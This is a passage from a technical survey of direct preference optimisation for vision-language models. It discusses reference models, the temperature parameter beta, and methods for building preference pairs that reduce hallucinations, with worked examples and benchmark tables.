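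The fading weight is no real obstacle to replacing a single word. Suppose the reference model writes a false word with a probability of 60% and the correct one with 0.1%. To make the two equally likely, training has to multiply the odds of the correct word against the false one by 600, which raises the log-odds by 6.4. The margin is then 0.64, and the pair still has a weight of 0.35. A correction that keeps most of the original text may consist of a few such replacements.

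Weights also shrink for pairs of ordinary answers when the reference model prefers the rejected one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −3 and the policy has reached $\Delta_\theta = -1$. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, but the weight has already dropped to 0.12. They tested three reference models of 8 billion parameters on a large text dataset, and even the best preferred the rejected answer in about 45% of the pairs. Pairs made by correcting a model's own hallucinations probably include many that the reference model ranks wrongly, since the model wrote the rejected answer itself.

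Off-policy rejected answers can also leave the model's most common hallucinations dominant after training, according to *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). This happens when the false statements in the data are not the ones the model tends to make. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), a study of text models, finds that off-policy answers work better in some cases, depending on how far the model's preference training has progressed.

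### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

The remedy of Yang and colleagues, OPA-DPO (for "on-policy alignment"), makes the corrections more likely before DPO begins:

1. The model answers questions about 4,800 images.
2. GPT-4V checks each answer sentence by sentence against the image and a given good answer, and rewrites false sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the corrected answers and on the given good ones.
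4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model and also uses it as the reference model. The corrected and the good answers are the chosen ones, and the model's original answers are the rejected ones.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reference model to the chosen answers as a substitute for a missing model. Yang and colleagues have the original model but choose to do the same. Their loss also includes input pairs and an anchor term, which later sections explain.

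They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 with and without the fine-tuning step, and also tested the fine-tuned model before DPO. The scores below are AMBER's Hal and Object HalBench's response-level rate, both in per cent, and lower is better.

| Training | 7B: Hal | 7B: Object HalBench | 13B: Hal | 13B: Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
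| DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

The two steps together clearly work better than either alone. It is less clear that DPO needs the fine-tuning to learn. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO lowers Hal by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the gains from the two steps are roughly additive. Proportionally, DPO helps more after fine-tuning, removing half of the hallucinated descriptions instead of a third. The larger model's results fit the theory better, because DPO lowers its Hal score by 4.3 points without fine-tuning and by 8.6 points after it.

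Some of the improvement comes from the model leaving things out. For the smaller model, Cover rose from 51.6 to 52.8 with fine-tuning, then fell to 47.9 with DPO. RLAIF-V, which takes both answers from the model itself, reached a Hal score of 16.2 with 16,000 examples but kept Cover at 50.4. It also had a higher average rating on MMHal-Bench, 3.00 against 2.83 for OPA-DPO. A stronger point in favour of OPA-DPO is how little data it needs. With only 600 examples, it hallucinated less than most of the methods compared. Adding more data barely improved the fine-tuned model but clearly improved the final one.

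To show that the KL penalty holds DPO back, Yang and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities along 200 heavily corrected answers. These are the average KL divergences per token:

| Models compared | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO only, and the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| After fine-tuning only, and the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| After both, and the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |
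| After both, and the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |

DPO changed the model only a little, whether or not fine-tuning came first. Most of the change came from fine-tuning, and without it the probabilities of the corrected answers hardly moved. These measurements don't show why DPO had so little effect. The learning rate, which scales each update, started 20 times higher for fine-tuning than for DPO, so the policy may have stayed close to its reference model because its updates were small. Repeating the DPO run with a higher learning rate or a lower $\beta$ would help to show whether the cause was the small updates or DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model.

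Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied a related problem in text models. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model tends to lose rare kinds of answers. Cha and Cho found that preference training works better before distillation than after it. They attribute this to the reference model, though they concede that the lost answers rarely have a probability of exactly zero. In a simulation that used clusters of points in place of answers, models that had lost some clusters were harder to train towards a rare one.

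In both studies, the policy also starts from the new reference model, so better results could come from the better starting point alone. The next two methods change only the reference model.

### A reference model that follows the policy

In 2024, Meta trained the image version of its open model Llama 3 with DPO and did not always keep the reference model frozen. Every few steps, the reference model's weights moved part of the way towards the policy's:

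$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \lambda\, \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. This is an exponential moving average, in which recent versions of the policy count more than older ones.

Updating the reference model restores some of the weight that a pair has lost. In the broccoli example, the pair's weight had fallen to 0.354. If the reference model follows the policy halfway, so that $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rises from −2 to 1, the margin shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 and the weight rises to 0.426. The policy therefore keeps learning from pairs that would have little weight with a frozen reference model. Meta reported that the model learned more from the data and did better in human evaluations. Meta also discarded older preference data once the models that wrote the answers had become too different from the current one.

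The disadvantage of updating the reference model is that it constrains the policy less. Each update limits only how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, and many small movements can add up to a large one. However, Yuan and colleagues cite later work on text in which updating the reference model reduced over-optimisation. Updating also means that the reference model's scores cannot be computed in advance, and that switching off an adapter no longer recovers the reference model.

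### Long videos and a reference model trained on short clips

A frozen reference model can handle some of the DPO training inputs poorly. InternVL2.5 was trained on videos of at most about 32 frames. When Huang, Li and colleagues hid a short clip among blank frames, the model answered questions about the clip less well, especially if the clip was in the middle. On Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.2% with 64 frames but 61.1% with 512. DPO on long videos would therefore compare the policy with unreliable probabilities from this model.

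LongVPO avoids the problem by showing the reference model less than the policy. Its first stage joins short clips into one long video $m$. The question concerns only one of them, the anchor clip $m_a$. The chosen answer is the model's answer to the question when it has the anchor clip, and the rejected answer draws on one of the other clips. The policy receives the whole video, while the reference model receives only the anchor clip:

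$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_a, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m_a, q)}\right).$$

Huang, Li and colleagues present the score on the anchor clip as an approximation of the score that a capable model would give on the whole video. The derivation of DPO permits this in any case, because the best policy can be computed relative to any reference distribution. Both answers share the same reference distribution here, so $Z$ still cancels.

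The change affects the start of training. The policy and the reference model begin with the same weights but have different inputs, so the log-ratios aren't zero. The reference model sees only the relevant clip and should clearly favour the chosen answer. The policy has to find that clip among the others, so it will usually favour the chosen answer less. The margin is then negative and the weight is above 0.5. The margin reaches zero when the policy, given the long video, favours the chosen answer over the rejected one as strongly as the reference model does given the clip alone.

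All this requires the other clips to be irrelevant, so Huang, Li and colleagues discard any clip that looks too similar to the anchor clip. When they inserted a similar clip instead, accuracy on the long-video test MLVU fell from 72.9% to 69.8%.

The second stage uses real long videos and the standard DPO loss. By then the model can find the relevant part of a long video, so the model from the end of the first stage serves as the new reference model and receives the full video. The two stages use 10,000 and 6,000 examples, without human labels for long videos. These are the accuracies of InternVL2.5 with up to 512 frames:

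| Test | Average length | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 68 minutes | 45.2 | 49.4 | 50.1 |
| MLVU | 11 minutes | 67.6 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| LongVideoBench | 8 minutes | 62.7 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| MVBench | 16 seconds | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first stage, but not all of it is due to the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same artificial videos also improved the results, though less than DPO did. The more direct evidence is that the first stage gave worse results on both general and long-video tests when the reference model received the full video. LongVPO also needed only about 70% of the full-video run's training time, which is close to what one would expect from much shorter reference passes.

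### Losses without a reference model

Another response to these problems is to drop the reference model. A well-known loss of this kind comes from *SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimisation. In place of the log-ratio, it uses the policy's average log-probability per token:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q) - \gamma\right).$$

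Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it partly replaces the reference model, because it stops long answers from scoring lower merely for being long. It doesn't correct for rare words. The target margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. The parameter $\beta$ still scales the scores, but it no longer controls how close the policy stays to a reference model.

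SimPO and DPO give the broccoli pair different starting weights. Suppose both answers have 40 tokens, and their average log-probabilities start at −1.00 for the chosen answer and −0.95 for the rejected one with the fork. With illustrative values of $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, SimPO gives the pair a starting weight of 0.65. A pair that the model already ranked correctly by the same amount would start at 0.60. In DPO, both would start at 0.5. SimPO puts more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly, and it avoids premature satisfaction. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) attributes this advantage to SimPO's reward, because a higher reward in training always means a higher average probability when the model generates text, which is often untrue of DPO.

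Without a reference model, however, nothing in the loss limits how far the policy moves from where it began. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO leaves more room for drift or collapse and can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues replace $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which keeps the reference model if it favours the chosen answer and otherwise treats it as neutral. On text benchmarks, this gave an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. Their experiments didn't include images.

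*ACPO* (Huang and colleagues, March 2026), which proposes a rival loss, compares DPO and SimPO on models that take images. Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3, the successor to InternVL2.5, in two sizes on about 320,000 private preference pairs. The table shows three of their tests. POPE has yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present, RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes, and the English part of OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

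| Test | 14B: before | 14B: DPO | 14B: SimPO | 8B: before | 8B: DPO | 8B: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.48 | 86.89 | 87.81 | 88.80 | 86.85 | 83.26 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.0 | 68.6 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
| OCRBench v2 | 45.6 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 44.9 |

SimPO did worse than DPO in five of the six comparisons, though one of the differences is only 0.2 points. The exception is POPE with the larger model. Huang and colleagues describe SimPO's 47.7 on OCRBench v2 as a collapse, but the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 45.6. The clearest loss is on POPE with the smaller model, where SimPO fell 5.5 points below the starting score and DPO fell 2.

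The comparison between SimPO and DPO is modest evidence for keeping the reference model. The SimPO runs used settings from the original work on text, which may not suit images. SimPO also differs from DPO in its length normalisation and target margin, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the missing reference model.

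## The temperature parameter β

In RLHF, $\beta$ is only the price of moving away from the reference model. It plays no part in fitting the reward model, so one can fit a reward model once and then try several prices. DPO learns the preferences and moves the policy in a single step, which gives $\beta$ a second job. It also sets how steeply the predicted preference rises as the policy moves. (It is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token.)

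### How far the policy moves

Let $h = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer. DPO predicts that a person picks the chosen answer with probability $\sigma(\beta h)$, an S-shaped curve whose slope at the centre is $\beta/4$. The gap of 6 in the broccoli example gave a probability of 65% with $\beta = 0.1$, but would give 95% with $\beta = 0.5$.

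Suppose that many people compare the same two answers, and a share $p$ of them pick the first. The average loss for this pair is

$$L(h) = -p \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-\beta h), \qquad L'(h) = \beta\big(\sigma(\beta h) - p\big).$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, so the optimal gap is

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1 - p} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\beta}.$$

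For $p = 0.9$, the logit is 2.2, so the optimal gap is about 22 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. Training should multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, at $\beta = 0.1$, and by $9^2 = 81$ at $\beta = 0.5$. RLHF has the same target, because its reward model would score the preferred answer 2.2 higher.

A factor of 3.5 billion can come from small changes to each token if the answers are long. With two 200-token descriptions, a gap of 22 can be split so that one gains 11 in log-probability and the other loses 11, which changes each token's probability by only about 5%. If the answers are "yes" and "no", the whole gap falls on one token. A reference model that was undecided between them would become a policy that gives the wrong word about three times in ten billion. Multimodal datasets often mix short answers with long descriptions,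 and the same $\beta$ allows much larger changes per token in the short ones.

Most datasets contain each pair only once, with one label. For a network that can memorise the label, $p$ is effectively 1 and the optimal gap is infinite. The size the gap reaches then depends on how long training lasts and how quickly the push from the pair fades. This push is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, the pair's weight from the gradient formula times the $\beta$ in front of it. At the first step $h$ is 0, so the push is $\beta/2$.

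| Gap $h$ | Push at $\beta = 0.1$ | Push at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 22 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |

The larger $\beta$ starts with five times the push of the smaller one, but the two are equal at a gap of about 5, and the larger has almost no effect from 10 onwards. If all pairs share one $\beta$, much of the initial difference disappears in practice, because common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. The push from the larger $\beta$ still fades at a smaller gap.

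### The values in use

Multimodal papers mostly set $\beta$ to 0.1, as Wang and colleagues do in *MDPO*. This value is largely carried over from work on text models, which had little evidence for it. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 on a task with film reviews, but did not meaningfully tune $\beta$ for their summarisation results.

*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested four values of $\beta$ with plain DPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers were deliberately flawed. In the table, lower is better for Hal and Object HalBench (response level), and higher is better for the rest. GQA and SEED-Bench test general question answering about images.

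| Training | Hal | Cover | Object HalBench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 35.7 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 30.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 29.4 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.4$ | 30.8 | 56.5 | 45.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers Hal by almost 6 points without reducing Cover. It also recovers 13 of the 17 points that the model had lost on GQA after DPO, which suggests that the policy drifted too far at 0.1. But Object HalBench gets slightly worse as $\beta$ rises, SEED-Bench moves up and down without a clear pattern, and no single value is best on all five measures.

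The best value of β also varies across other sweeps. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), whose method uses several rejected examples per comparison, reports the best MMHal-Bench results between 0.45 and 0.75. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) tests values from 0.05 to 0.5 on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that answers questions about images and also generates them. The model's question-answering score was highest at 0.1 and slightly lower at 0.5, but the differences were only about 0.02, with three runs of 200 test items each, so they could easily be due to chance.

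Very low values carry some risk, at least in text models. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the number of confident hallucinations on 22,267 questions from 1,595 to 1,701. The model's confidence also became a slightly worse guide to its accuracy. The effect is fairly small for a fourfold change in $\beta$.

### A different β for different pairs

The best $\beta$ may depend on how similar the two answers in each pair are. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argued this for text models in *β-DPO*. Their first dataset contained dialogues in which people had picked one of two fairly similar answers. For the second, they created easier pairs by replacing the rejected answers with a small model's output. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win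 rate from 42% to 33% on the similar pairs, but a higher $\beta$ helped on the easy pairs. Wu and colleagues concluded that easy pairs call for caution because the policy can overfit to them.

Their method sets $\beta$ anew for each batch, the group of pairs that training processes in one step:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big].$$

Here $\bar M$ is the average margin between the implicit rewards in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average of these margins, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusually large or small margins. Setting $\beta$ separately for each pair lowered the win rate. On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 17% with this approach, compared with 29% for plain DPO and 35% with one $\beta$ for each batch.

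On the original dialogues, plain DPO had a win rate of 26.2% with a 410-million-parameter model and 51.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. β-DPO raised these to 30.2% and 57.1%. Most of the smaller model's gain came from dropping pairs, which alone raised the win rate to 29.0%. For the larger model, varying $\beta$ alone helped more than dropping pairs alone (55.2% against 53.4%).

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, also raise $\beta$ on clear pairs, but for the opposite reason: they want the model to learn more from them. Their dataset has about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety. Over two months, more than 50 annotators ranked the answers of several strong models, which produced 120,000 pairs. Many of these pairs join neighbouring ranks, where the preference is slight. To tell slight preferences from clear ones, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter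 reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. It agreed with the human ranking on 85% of 170 test pairs, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. With $\delta$ for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, they set

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\mathrm{ori}}\Big(1 + w\big(1 - e^{-k\delta}\big)\Big).$$

The parameter $w$ limits the increase, and $k$ sets how quickly $\beta$ approaches the limit. With their defaults ($\beta_{\mathrm{ori}} = 0.1$, $w = k = 0.5$), $\beta$ is 0.12 for a score difference of 1 and 0.143 for a difference of 4, and it never exceeds 0.15. (The formula would go below 0.1 if the reward model disagreed with the annotators, but Zhang and colleagues keep $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.15.)

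### Why a higher β can mean more learning or more caution

The gradient explains how the same change can serve both purposes. Writing $z = \beta h$ for the pair's margin, the effect of a small increase in $\beta$ on the push is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) = \sigma(-z)\big(1 - z\,\sigma(z)\big).$$

This is positive for margins below about 1.28 and negative above that. Raising $\beta$ on a pair therefore strengthens its gradient until the predicted preference for the chosen answer reaches about 78%, and weakens it afterwards.

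The two methods also raise $\beta$ at different times. MM-RLHF sets $\beta$ using a separate reward model, so a clear pair has a high $\beta$ from the first step, when its margin is 0 and the push is $\beta/2$. β-DPO uses the policy's own margins, which all start at 0, so its $\beta$ rises only for batches whose pairs the policy already separates better than average. Once those margins are well above 1.28, the higher $\beta$ weakens the push.

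MM-RLHF's higher $\beta$ strengthens the initial push but also shrinks the optimal gap. If the chosen answer's true reward lead is $\delta = 4$, the initial push rises from 0.05 with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 to 0.072, while the optimal gap falls from 40 to 28. Multiplying the loss of clear pairs by a constant would instead give them more influence throughout training, because it would scale the push by the same factor at every margin and leave the optimal gap unchanged.

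It is hard to tell how much the varying $\beta$ contributes to MM-RLHF's results. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The MMHal-Bench rating rose from 3.22 to 4.08, although the hallucination rate stayed at 38.5%. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they include the effects of the new data and of an added fine-tuning loss. Zhang and colleagues also report an improvement over ordinary DPO on the same data, but only in a chart, from runs on a fifth of the dataset.

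They also tried using the policy's own margins as the signal, but this did not work. They suggest that either their hand-ranked data contained too little noise for the method to matter, or the implicit reward is too unreliable in multimodal models.

### Hard pairs and the state of the model

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA*, did get a gain from the policy's own margins on images. Some of them had also worked on β-DPO. They multiply $\beta$ by two factors, one for the pair and one for the model's current state:

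$$\beta_{\mathrm{pair}} = \beta \cdot \frac{\sigma(s)}{\sigma(\bar s)} \cdot \frac{\sigma(R)}{\sigma(\bar R)}.$$

For the first factor, a language model splits both answers into simple statements, and CLIP scores how well each statement matches the image. The method converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The chosen answer's total share minus the rejected one's is $s$, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s$ over the dataset. A pair with a large $s$ counts as easy and receives a higher $\beta$. Because the shares are summed, an answer with more statements tends to score higher, so $s$ partly measures length. In the second factor, $R$ reflects the policy's average margin on the current batch, excluding the most extreme pairs, and $\bar R$ is a running average.

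Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 22,000 existing preference pairs with a base $\beta$ of 0.1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 21.7% with plain DPO, 17.5% with the first factor alone, 12.0% with the second alone and 9.1% with both. Leaving out extreme pairs explains little of this drop, since the second factor still lowered the rate to 13.3% without that step. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the full method lowered the rate from 15.5% to 10.9%. MMHal-Bench ratings also rose, from 2.15 to 2.76 for the smaller model and from 2.59 to 2.89 for the larger. This is the strongest result for a varying $\beta$ on images, although the comparison is with DPO at only one value of $\beta$, 0.1.

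The baseline's low $\beta$ accounts for most of the gains on Hal and GQA that Qiu and colleagues report for their method, DA-DPO. DA-DPO estimates how easy a pair is from CLIP scores and from the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gives the two answers. It then multiplies a base $\beta$ of 0.2 by a factor between 1 and 2, so $\beta$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. Compared with plain DPO at 0.1, DA-DPO lowers Hal from 35.7 to 28.0 and raises GQA from 45.3 to 59.8. But plain DPO reaches 29.4 on Hal with $\beta$ fixed at 0.3, and 58.9 on GQA with $\beta$ fixed at 0.4.

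Varying $\beta$ does seem to help on the other two tests. DA-DPO scores 39.7 on Object HalBench and 64.8 on SEED-Bench, both better than plain DPO at any of the four values. The objection is also weaker for DAMA because its factors compare each quantity with its own average, so they should stay close to 1 overall.

### One β for answer pairs and input pairs

Some methods add input pairs, which keep the answer the same and change the image. The RLHF objective has a single weight, $\beta$, on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it provides no basis for using a second $\beta$ for these pairs. However, input pairs and ordinary answer pairs can behave very differently in training.

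In *AdaViP* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the rejected image is the original with an important object removed. The policy learned to separate these input pairs much faster than the answer pairs. One likely reason is that every word that depends on the missing object can widen the gap, whereas two answers that differ in one detail share all the text before it. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 73.9% before training to 64.8% after DPO on answer pairs alone, and to 51.8% after DPO on both kinds of pair with equal weight.

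AdaViP instead compares the good combination of image and answer with both bad ones at once. Training then pushes harder against whichever bad combination currently has the higher implicit reward. The input pairs dominated only briefly before the weight shifted to the answer pairs, and accuracy rose to 79.9%. $\beta$ was 0.1 throughout, so the improvement came from the balance between the pairs. It is not known whether using two values of $\beta$ would work as well.

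Giving both kinds of pair the same weight and the same $\beta$ can work. *MDPO* does this, with an added anchor term, and lowers LLaVA-1.5's Hal score from 36.4 to 24.5 in Qiu and colleagues' comparison. If the input pairs dominate training, a higher $\beta$ for them would make their gradient fade sooner but also start out larger. Lowering the weight of their loss would shrink their gradient from the first step, so it seems the better setting to try first.

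## Preference pairs that differ in the answer

An answer pair consists of two answers to the same question about the same image, with a label for the better one. In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed five main ways of making such pairs, and most later methods build on one of them. The five differ in who writes the answers and who judges them, which affects what a model can learn from the pairs.

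One photograph, used in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024), can illustrate all five. It shows two men in a small boat, one rowing and the other watching a television that stands in the boat. There are no fishing poles, but a model that relies on its language prior may well mention some when describing the photograph.

### People correct the model's errors

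For the RLHF-V dataset, Yu and colleagues had an open model called Muffin answer 1,400 prompts. Annotators then rewrote the false passages and left everything else unchanged. Suppose Muffin writes, "Two men are fishing from a small boat," and the annotator replaces "fishing from" with "sitting in". The corrected sentence becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Of the corrections, 41% fixed wrong objects, 20% wrong positions and 17% wrong numbers.

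Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two answers into three parts: real differences in quality, superficial features that correlate with quality in the dataset, and random variation in wording. The model should learn only the first. A pair of independently written answers contains all three, and annotators often can't agree on a ranking when each answer has its own mistakes. Pairing an answer with a corrected version of itself removes most of the other two. With 200 corrections, Yu and colleagues reached about the same hallucination rate as with roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF.

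In Yu and colleagues' human evaluation of 146 answers, the share containing a hallucination fell from 74.7% for Muffin to 55.5%. Half of this improvement came from preference training on the corrections. The other half came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions with human answers, which alone lowered the share to 65.1%. This fine-tuning did not reduce false objects, and the whole improvement there (from 34.3% to 21.9%) came from preference training.

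Corrections take a lot of human work, so the dataset is small and covers a narrow range of tasks. *Silkie* reports that training Qwen-VL-Chat, another open model, on these pairs improved its MMHal-Bench rating but lowered its scores on MM-Vet, a general test, and on the reasoning part of MME, another test.

### A stronger model ranks answers from many models

*Silkie* uses GPT-4V to judge answers, so nobody has to write corrections. Its dataset contains 80,258 instructions about 65,000 images. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answered each instruction. GPT-4V then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Any two answers with different average ratings form a pair, with the higher-rated one preferred, so one instruction can produce up to six pairs.

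Averaging scores for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics can favour an answer that contains a hallucination. Suppose one model describes the boat correctly in a single sentence and scores 3, 5 and 5, an average of 4.33. Another writes a detailed paragraph but mentions a fishing pole that isn't there. It scores 5, 4 and 5, an average of 4.67, so its paragraph becomes the chosen answer.

GPT-4V, the judge, agreed with human annotators in 83.1% of 100 comparisons. But it was also one of the twelve models being judged, and it gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, compared with 3.98 for the next best model. It probably was the best of the twelve, though *Silkie* concedes that GPT-4V may favour its own detailed style. After DPO on this data, Qwen-VL-Chat's MMHal-Bench score rose only from 2.89 to 3.02. Its MM-Vet score rose more, from 45.7 to 49.9, so the pairs seem to have improved general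 ability more than truthfulness.

A more recent approach gives the judge a separate checklist for each image. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) use strong reasoning models to write these checklists, called rubrics, for a pool of 300,000 instructions. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 and is classed as essential or additional. For the boat, a rubric might give 3 points each for the two men in the boat, the rowing and the television, and 1 point for other boats in the background. An answer that includes all four scores 10. An answer that mentions the two men and the other boats, but says the men are fishing and leaves out the television, scores 4.

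The model in training writes 32 answers to each prompt. A judge scores each answer three times, giving no, half or full credit on each criterion, and the median is used. A chosen answer must satisfy the essential criteria, with half credit on at most one of them. A rejected answer must fail at least one essential criterion or get half credit on at least two. The chosen answer must also outscore the rejected one by a minimum margin, which was 5 points in the ablation tests. No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

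For Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, training helped or hurt depending on how answers were judged. When pairs depended only on whether the final answer was right, the model's average on three tests of diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning fell from 81.1 to 75.8. When answers were judged with rubrics, it rose to 82.7. Both versions started from the same model and used its own answers. Judging only the final answer probably did worse because a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, which training then reinforces.

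On a broader in-house test, the rubric method raised the model's score from 59.5 to 61.0. Without the rules on essential criteria, training lowered the score to 58.4.

Checklists can miss hallucinations. A description that meets all four criteria but invents a fishing pole still scores 10, unless a criterion covers what the men are holding. Yu, Hong and colleagues compare the two ways of choosing pairs on three public tests, none of which measures this kind of error.

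### Planting errors in a good answer

POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts with an answer that is already considered good and makes a worse one from it. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's fine-tuning data and used the existing answers as the chosen ones. To make the rejected answers, GPT-4V added errors of three kinds: objects that are not in the picture but often occur with those that are, wrong relations, and wrong attributes. In its version of the boat description, the men have fishing poles and both are watching the television. This takes one GPT-4V edit per example, and no judge is needed because the added errors make the edited answer worse.

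That assumes the original answer was right, but some of LLaVA's fine-tuning answers contain hallucinations. The planted errors are also ones that GPT-4V generated to be plausible, and they may not match the mistakes that the model being trained tends to make.

Zhou and colleagues address the second problem in a further training stage that uses the model's own errors. They add noise to the image and record the model's most likely next token at each position, given the preceding words of the good answer. These tokens form the rejected answer. In their example, the text has mentioned a knife and the next object should be a plate. Moderate noise makes "fork" more likely than "plate", but with too much noise the model's choice becomes "pixel". Their loss also scores the rejected answer with the noisy image, which makes the pair partly an input pair, the subject of the next section.

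HALVA, another method from 2024, also inserts errors into correct answers but compares the two versions phrase by phrase. It used about 21,500 examples to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

### A stronger model rewrites the errors

HA-DPO, the method from *Beyond Hallucinations*, uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators to make the corrections in RLHF-V. If the model being trained describes a boat and wrongly mentions fishing, GPT-4 rewrites that passage, and the rewritten description becomes the chosen answer. HSA-DPO (2024) uses the same approach with feedback from GPT-4 and GPT-4V. OPA-DPO does too, but fine-tunes the model on the corrections before DPO.

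Using a model to correct the answers is cheaper than human correction, and the rejected answers contain real mistakes by the model in training. It also works when every answer that model writes is wrong, whereas a ranking can only pick the least bad one. But the correcting model can overlook an error or introduce a new one, and nobody checks its version. The correction may also contain words that the model in training would hardly ever write, which are harder to learn.

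Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, apply the idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They found that a hallucination in the reasoning usually led to a hallucinated answer, while reasoning without one almost always led to an answer without hallucinations. They therefore use Qwen3-VL to correct the reasoning. It receives the image, the question and a known good answer, and checks the reasoning sentence by sentence. If the reasoning for the boat picture says that the men must be fishing because they are out on the water, Qwen3-VL removes that step.

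Fang and colleagues use the original chain as one rejected answer and have the model write two more. It writes one with random masks hiding part of the image, and the other with a prompt to rely on what it already knows and partly ignore the image. The loss scores all of these chains with the original image, so they still form answer pairs.

### The model writes both answers

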